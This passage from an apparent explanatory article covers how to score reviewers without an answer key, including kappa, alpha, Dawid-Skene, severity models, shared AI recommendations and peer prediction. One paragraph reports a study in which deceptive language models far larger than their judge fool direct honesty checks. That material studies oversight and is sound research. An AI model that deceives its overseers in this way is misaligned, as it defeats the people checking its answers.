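The reviewers are equally accurate in both batches, yet kappa falls by more than half. The lower figure is defensible, because when invalid claims are rare, each reviewer agrees with only 36% of the other's rejections, about two thirds of which are mistakes. But because kappa depends on how common invalid claims are, it is a poor way to compare teams that handle different kinds of claims, and any fixed cut-off for "good" agreement has the same problem. If both reviewers accept everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

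Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to cases that only some of them judged, and to ordered answers, where adjacent answers should count as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Alpha can also be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked people whether an AI shopping agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. When the item was a final sale, nearly everyone chose "confirm first". Two people judging the same case gave the same answer 71% of the time, but alpha was 0.03.

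### Reliability is not validity

Kappa and alpha measure reliability (whether different people give the same answers), not validity (whether those answers are right). Reviewers who all learned from the textbook with the eyelid error could have a kappa of 1 and still reject every eyelid claim that should have been paid.

Scoring reviewers by their agreement with fallible colleagues can also make a good reviewer look bad. Resnick and colleagues calculated the scores of a simulated classifier that is right 99% of the time, and the same arithmetic applies to a person. When the raters are noisy, with a kappa of 0.25 among themselves, the classifier agrees with a single rater only 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. Even when the raters' kappa is 0.82, it agrees with a single rater only 94% of the time.

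Resnick and colleagues show that knowing the raters' error rate is not enough to correct a reviewer's score. Suppose the raters' labels are right on 90% of cases. A reviewer who is always right will match 90% of the labels, but so will one who repeats all the raters' mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones, and who is therefore right on only 80% of cases. Unless we assume something about how far the reviewer's mistakes overlap with the raters', a score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy from 80% to 100%.

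### Estimating error rates from agreement: Dawid and Skene

Most methods for scoring people without correct answers do make such an assumption. The best known comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patients' records when nobody has the true response. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, set out the steps:

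1. Guess the correct answer to every case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth. Count how common each answer is, and how often each reviewer gives each answer when a given answer is "true". The second count is the reviewer's confusion matrix, which records wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.
3. Use the counts to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case, giving more weight to reviewers who appear more accurate.
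4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, one good reviewer can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose valid and invalid claims are equally common, one reviewer appears to be right 90% of the time, and two others 60%. If the good reviewer rejects a claim and the other two accept it, the odds that the claim is invalid are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so the method gives an 80% probability that the good reviewer is right.

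It may seem impossible to get accuracy out of agreement alone, but the algebra is simple in a two-option task where each reviewer is equally accurate on both answers. If two reviewers are right with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are unrelated, their agreement rate *a₁₂* satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1).

Three reviewers give three such equations with three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the reviewer who belongs to the first two pairs, (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *p₁* is 0.9. The other two come out at 0.8 and 0.7. (Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit equally well, so one also has to assume that reviewers are better than chance.)

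Some evidence suggests that scoring without an answer key can work. Jung and Lease estimated the performance of ten programs, each from a different team, that had labelled 16,758 examples as relevant or not. They used only the programs' labels, and on three of four measures their estimates correlated highly with scores based on expert judgments. The Dawid and Skene approach did better than scoring against a majority vote, but typically no better than a much simpler method that scored each program against labels drawn at random from all ten.

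### Separating severe reviewers from difficult cases

The basic method assumes that a reviewer has the same chance of error on every case with the same correct answer. When some claims are harder for everyone, the method overestimates reviewers' accuracy. Suppose half the claims are hard, and every reviewer is right on 98% of easy claims and 70% of hard ones, or 84% overall. The formula above gives an accuracy of about 87%.

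*Whose Vote Should Count More* scores labellers without correct answers by estimating each person's expertise together with the difficulty of each image. It models the chance of a correct label as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the person's expertise and β is how easy the image is. Someone with an expertise of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25.

Expertise in this sense doesn't distinguish a strict reviewer from a lenient one. Models from educational testing, known as Rasch models, do:

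log(chance of rejecting ÷ chance of accepting) = reviewer's severity − claim's merit

Suppose reviewers E and G each reject 40% of their claims, so they look equally strict. A senior colleague then reads a sample of each reviewer's claims without seeing their decisions, and rejects 20% of E's and 60% of G's. E's odds of rejecting a claim (0.4/0.6) are 2.67 times the colleague's odds on E's claims (0.2/0.8), while G's are 0.44 times the colleague's odds on G's claims (0.6/0.4). If the claims within each reviewer's set are about equally doubtful, E's odds of rejecting a given claim are six times G's. E would then have an 86% chance of rejecting a claim that G had a 50% chance of rejecting.

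The comparison is possible only because the colleague judged claims from both piles. If no claim or reviewer links two teams, the model can't separate differences in the teams' strictness from differences in the quality of their claims.

Severity is also relative. These models show that E is stricter than G, but not which is closer to the truth. If everyone rejects a claim because the screen recommended rejection, the model will attribute the rejections to the claim's low merit rather than to the recommendation.

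Merit may also be a matter of degree. Dawid and Skene's model sorts cases into separate classes. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine ratings from AI judges, points out that this model is wrong when the underlying quality is continuous. A severity model is more useful to an office that scores claims from 0 to 10.

### What happens when reviewers share a model

All these methods rely on conditional independence: once the truth is known, one reviewer's answer must give no further clue to another's. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, state it formally. For reviewers' answers *J₁* to *Jₖ* and a correct answer *T*,

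P(J₁, …, Jₖ | T) = P(J₁ | T) × … × P(Jₖ | T).

(The difficulty models require the same thing once both the truth and the difficulty of the case are known.)

Suppose three reviewers accept whatever their model recommends, as V did. The model is right on 90% of cases in a two-option task where both answers are equally common. A fourth reviewer works without the model, is right on 95% of cases, and makes errors unrelated to the model's. The fourth reviewer agrees with the other three when all four are right (0.95 × 0.90) or all four are wrong (0.05 × 0.10), which is 86% of the time.

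| | True accuracy | Average agreement with the other three | Accuracy estimated by Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three copiers | 90% | 95.3% | 100% |
| The fourth reviewer | 95% | 86% | 86% |

The method gives the best of the four reviewers the worst score because it assumes that reviewers make errors independently. The other three never disagree with each other, and under that assumption the only explanation is that they never make errors. The method therefore counts every disagreement with them as the fourth reviewer's mistake.

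The four reviewers amount to two separate sources, and their answers determine only the product (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1) = 0.72, where p₁ and p₂ are the sources' accuracies. Accuracies of 90% and 95% give that product, and so do 100% and 86%. More data of the same kind won't show which pair is right, so the office needs outside information, such as planted cases on which the model is wrong.

Combining verdicts can still go wrong when everyone's true accuracy is known. Suppose the three copiers reject a claim and the fourth reviewer accepts it. Multiplying the evidence as if it came from four independent people gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9 to 19 in favour of rejection, a probability of 97%. But the copiers are really one source, so the correct odds are 9 to 19, or 32%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes conditional independence can keep making a constant share of mistakes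 however many judges are added, even when every judge is better than chance.

The reasoning behind consensus scores can be written as an argument:

1. Each reviewer's answer tends towards the correct one.
2. Apart from the correct answer, nothing makes reviewers give the same answer. **(This premise fails.)**
3. So when reviewers agree, it is because they are right.
4. So the reviewer who agrees most with the others is the most skilled.

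Premise 1 holds for the copiers, who are right 90% of the time. Premise 2 is conditional independence, which can fail when reviewers share a recommendation because it gives them another reason to agree.

Showing reviewers the same suggested answers can greatly increase how often they agree on them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which people hired online marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 quotations from community meetings in New York, with five people per quotation. When people saw no suggestions, 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by at least three of the five people, and 8% were chosen by all five. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, 38% were chosen by all five.

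Schroeder and colleagues warn that showing several people the same suggestions inherently raises measures of agreement between them. An office that measured agreement would then conclude that its staff had become much more reliable. Some of the increase may be real improvement, since a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a tired reader would miss, but agreement can't show how much because nobody has a correct answer for these quotations. The number of quotations given the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 when people saw suggestions as text, which would change what a researcher reported about the meetings.

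AI judges on a panel may not be independent even when no one shows them advice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models carried about as much information as two independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each of seven model families left 1.93 effective votes, so using models from different companies didn't restore independence. On one of four datasets, the Dawid and Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote.

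### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by how well their answers predict other people's answers. Economists developed it to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check, such as product reviews. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2005 scheme by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in which the organiser already knows how people's honest impressions are related.

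Suppose an office knows that a second careful reviewer finds a claim invalid 70% of the time when the first finds it invalid, and 10% of the time when the first finds it valid. If a reviewer reports "invalid", the office predicts a 70% chance that a colleague will say the same, and the reviewer's penalty is the Brier score of that prediction. A reviewer who thinks the claim is invalid expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for saying so. Reporting "valid" would change the prediction to 10% and raise the expected penalty to (0.1 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.57. The reviewer therefore expects a lower penalty for reporting honestly, provided that the colleague is honest too.

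Organisers rarely know those percentages, so later schemes estimate the relation from answers to many similar questions. One of them, correlated agreement, gives a reviewer a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same case and takes one away when the reviewer's answer to that case matches the colleague's answer to a different case. Someone who always says "valid" gains nothing, because their answer matches the colleague's equally often in both comparisons. When there are two possible answers, the average score is observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the numerator of kappa.

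Another approach is to ask people to predict how others will answer. Lu and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's famous big city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. If 35% of people say no but the average prediction was 25%, "no" is more popular than expected, so some methods choose it. These methods can choose the correct answer even when only a minority knows it, provided those people know they are in the minority.

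Researchers now use peer prediction on AI systems too. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer:

score = log P(third model's answer | first model's answer) − log P(third model's answer)

When the models being scored were deceptive and 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, asking the judge directly which answers were honest worked worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. In theory, if all participants share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, the equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly gives each of them their highest expected score. A large and varied pool of participants can partly replace that assumption. But an honest answer here means the one the participant believes, so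 the theory doesn't guarantee that peer prediction will catch a sincere mistake that everybody shares.

Correlated agreement also doesn't stop reviewers from settling on a shortcut. If all of a reviewer's colleagues copy the model, the best way to predict their answers is to copy it too. In the example of four reviewers, the three who copy the model score 0.45 each on average, and the fourth scores 0.36.

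### Comparing only cases with the same recommendation

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to catch people who are paid for their own judgment but hand in a language model's. The organiser asks a language model the same questions and gives credit only for agreement that the model's answers can't explain:

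1. Sort the questions by the model's answer, so that all the questions it answered "reject" are in one group and all those it answered "accept" are in another.
2. Within a group, take a question that the reviewer answered and pick a random colleague who answered it too. Add a point if their answers agree.
3. Pick another question from the same group that the colleague answered. Subtract a point if the colleague's answer to it agrees with the reviewer's answer to the original question.
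4. Average these results within each group, weight each group by its share of the questions, and add them up.

In a two-option task, two reviewers agree when they give the same answer. With more options, the method counts a pair of answers as agreement if, in the data, the pair occurs more often on the same question than on different questions.

A reviewer who always copies will say "reject" for every case in the "reject" group. If a colleague rejects 86% of those cases, the copier gains a point 86% of the time in step 2 and loses one 86% of the time in step 3. The copier's expected score is zero, whether the colleague reviews carefully or also copies.

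Two careful reviewers score higher. Suppose each is right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, and the model is right 90% of the time. The reviewers agree on 90.5% of cases. Among the cases the model marked "reject", each reviewer says "reject" 86% of the time, so their answers on two different cases match 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9% of the time. Each therefore scores 0.905 − 0.759 = 0.146 when paired with the other.

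A careful reviewer whose colleagues all copy also earns zero, because there is no independent answer for theirs to match. The fourth reviewer would therefore tie with the three copiers. Adding a fifth reviewer with the same skill and independence makes the difference:

| Average score among five reviewers | Each of the three copiers | Each of the two careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement | 0.43 | 0.37 |
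| Correlated agreement within groups | 0 | 0.036 |

### How well the method worked

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of human judgments. In one, five workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. Five language models, from GPT-4 to small open ones, answered every question three times so that the researchers could treat some answers as a cheater's and others as the organiser's.

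They checked four assumptions. "Related" here means related among questions to which the organiser's model gave the same answer.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| A cheater's answers are unrelated to an honest worker's | Failed |
| Two cheaters' answers are unrelated to each other | Failed |
| Two honest workers are more closely related than a cheater and an honest worker | Held if the cheater and the organiser used the same model |
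| Two honest workers are more closely related than two cheaters | Generally held under the same condition |

The strong assumptions failed because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one of its answers doesn't fully explain what two other runs have in common. A claims office has an advantage because it knows exactly which recommendation each reviewer saw.

The two weaker assumptions are enough to guarantee that honest work pays better than what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, such as answering some questions honestly and copying or guessing the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who works out an answer and then blends it with the model's. The researchers consider such blending unrealistic for workers trying to save effort. But a reviewer's job is to read the file, see the recommendation and weigh the two. Y does this, so the guarantee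 doesn't cover Y.

To test how well the scores detect cheaters, the researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, and others guessed or usually gave the most common answer. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over many mixtures of workers and cheaters.

| Labels | Dawid and Skene | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
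|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting the questions by the model's answer helped only slightly on the comments but a great deal on the preferences, especially in unfavourable mixtures. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the two older methods had AUCs of 0.43 or less, so they ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not. The lowest tenth for the new method began at 0.77. The Dawid and Skene method works well when cheaters are few or use different models, because the cheaters then stand out from the crowd.

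These results depend on the simulation. Zhang and colleagues counted every original worker as honest, though some may have cheated, and the simulated copiers never edited an answer. The language models are also several generations old. The researchers acknowledge that if models become much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains among people after sorting may come from shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

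### Why a reviewer who rightly agrees may earn little

A low score can also mean that the model is good. For two reviewers of accuracy *p* with unrelated errors, working with a model of accuracy *m* in the balanced two-option task, the expected score is

2 × m(1 − m) × (2p − 1)².

When *p* is 0.95, the expected score is 0.146 if the model is right 90% of the time and 0.016 if it is right 99% of the time. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but the better model makes fewer errors for them both to catch. If the model made no errors, a perfect reviewer who read every file would score zero, as would a reviewer who opened none of them.

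An office that paid by this score would therefore cut its reviewers' pay whenever it improved the model. It should compare reviewers only on similar cases with the same version of the model, and shouldn't take a score near zero as proof of copying. The score has one advantage over a minimum override rate, which is that it doesn't reward overriding claims at random. Random overrides match a colleague's answer to the same claim no more often than they match the colleague's answers to other claims.

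Scoring reviewers by how often they agree with each other also undervalues rare expertise. If only one reviewer in the office can read doctors' handwriting, nobody else will confirm the errors that reviewer finds, so the reviewer gets no credit for correcting them.

### When reviewers disagree about values

In the shopping study by Shimizu and colleagues, the question had no single right answer, so people could disagree without anyone being wrong, unlike in the cases discussed so far. Fifteen people judged 270 cases, giving 1,110 answers. Each case described a shopper, a product or hotel room, the evidence about it, the price and the return policy. Participants imagined being the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do without asking.

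Alpha was about 0.25. Even when everything favoured the purchase, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They agreed most about final sales, and least about suspicious bargains and items that didn't suit the shopper's taste. On the latter, two people gave the same answer 34% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement, because each person's answers followed a pattern specific to that person. A statistical model fitted to some of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of about 72%. The same kind of model fitted to everyone else's answers was between 30% and 68% accurate, depending on the person. Nobody judged the same case twice, so occasion noise may still explain part of the disagreement. The participants were also acquaintances of the researchers and were playing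 a role. Two of the researchers supplied 30% of the answers, although alpha was still 0.23 without them.

Scoring reviewers against the majority would penalise them for being more or less cautious than average. Resnick and colleagues propose scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the results. Suppose 60% of people would allow every purchase in a batch, and an agent always buys. A randomly chosen person approves of its decision 60% of the time, which is a fair measure of how well it serves people. The agent scores 65% against the majority of three people and 68% against the majority of five. Its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though 40% of people still object to every purchase.

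They also recommend averaging over individual raters for some questions that do have a right answer, if an obvious mistake is worse than a borderline one. A hospital may face more blame for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have seen than one that 60% would have seen. Averaging over individual raters penalises the obvious mistake more, because the reviewer disagrees with more of them.

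If there is a right answer and every mistake does equal harm, neither approach is reliable. Resnick and colleagues give an example where one classifier is right on 74% of cases and another on 64%. Scoring against single raters barely puts them in the correct order (61.5% and 61.4%), while scoring against the majority of three reverses it (63.1% and 63.3%). They prove that no panel of a fixed size is guaranteed to reproduce the true score. They think these conditions are uncommon in combination, but both may well hold in a claims office, since a wrongly rejected claimant loses the same money whether or not the error was obvious.

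A claims office can reduce the problem by asking reviewers about facts and values separately. It can ask whether the traveller left the bag unattended and for how long. These are questions of fact, so the office can score the answers if evidence turns up later. Whether ten minutes is too long is a question of policy. The office can set a rule and check whether reviewers apply it, or leave the judgment to them and report how much they differ. If it leaves the judgment to them, a claimant's result will depend partly on which reviewer gets the file, and the office should know this before it calls any reviewer inaccurate.

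The raters used for comparison must come from the population whose views matter, and they must answer without seeing the model's recommendation. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found. The score was 0.47 when GPT-4 was compared with people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 when it was compared with people who had seen its suggestions.
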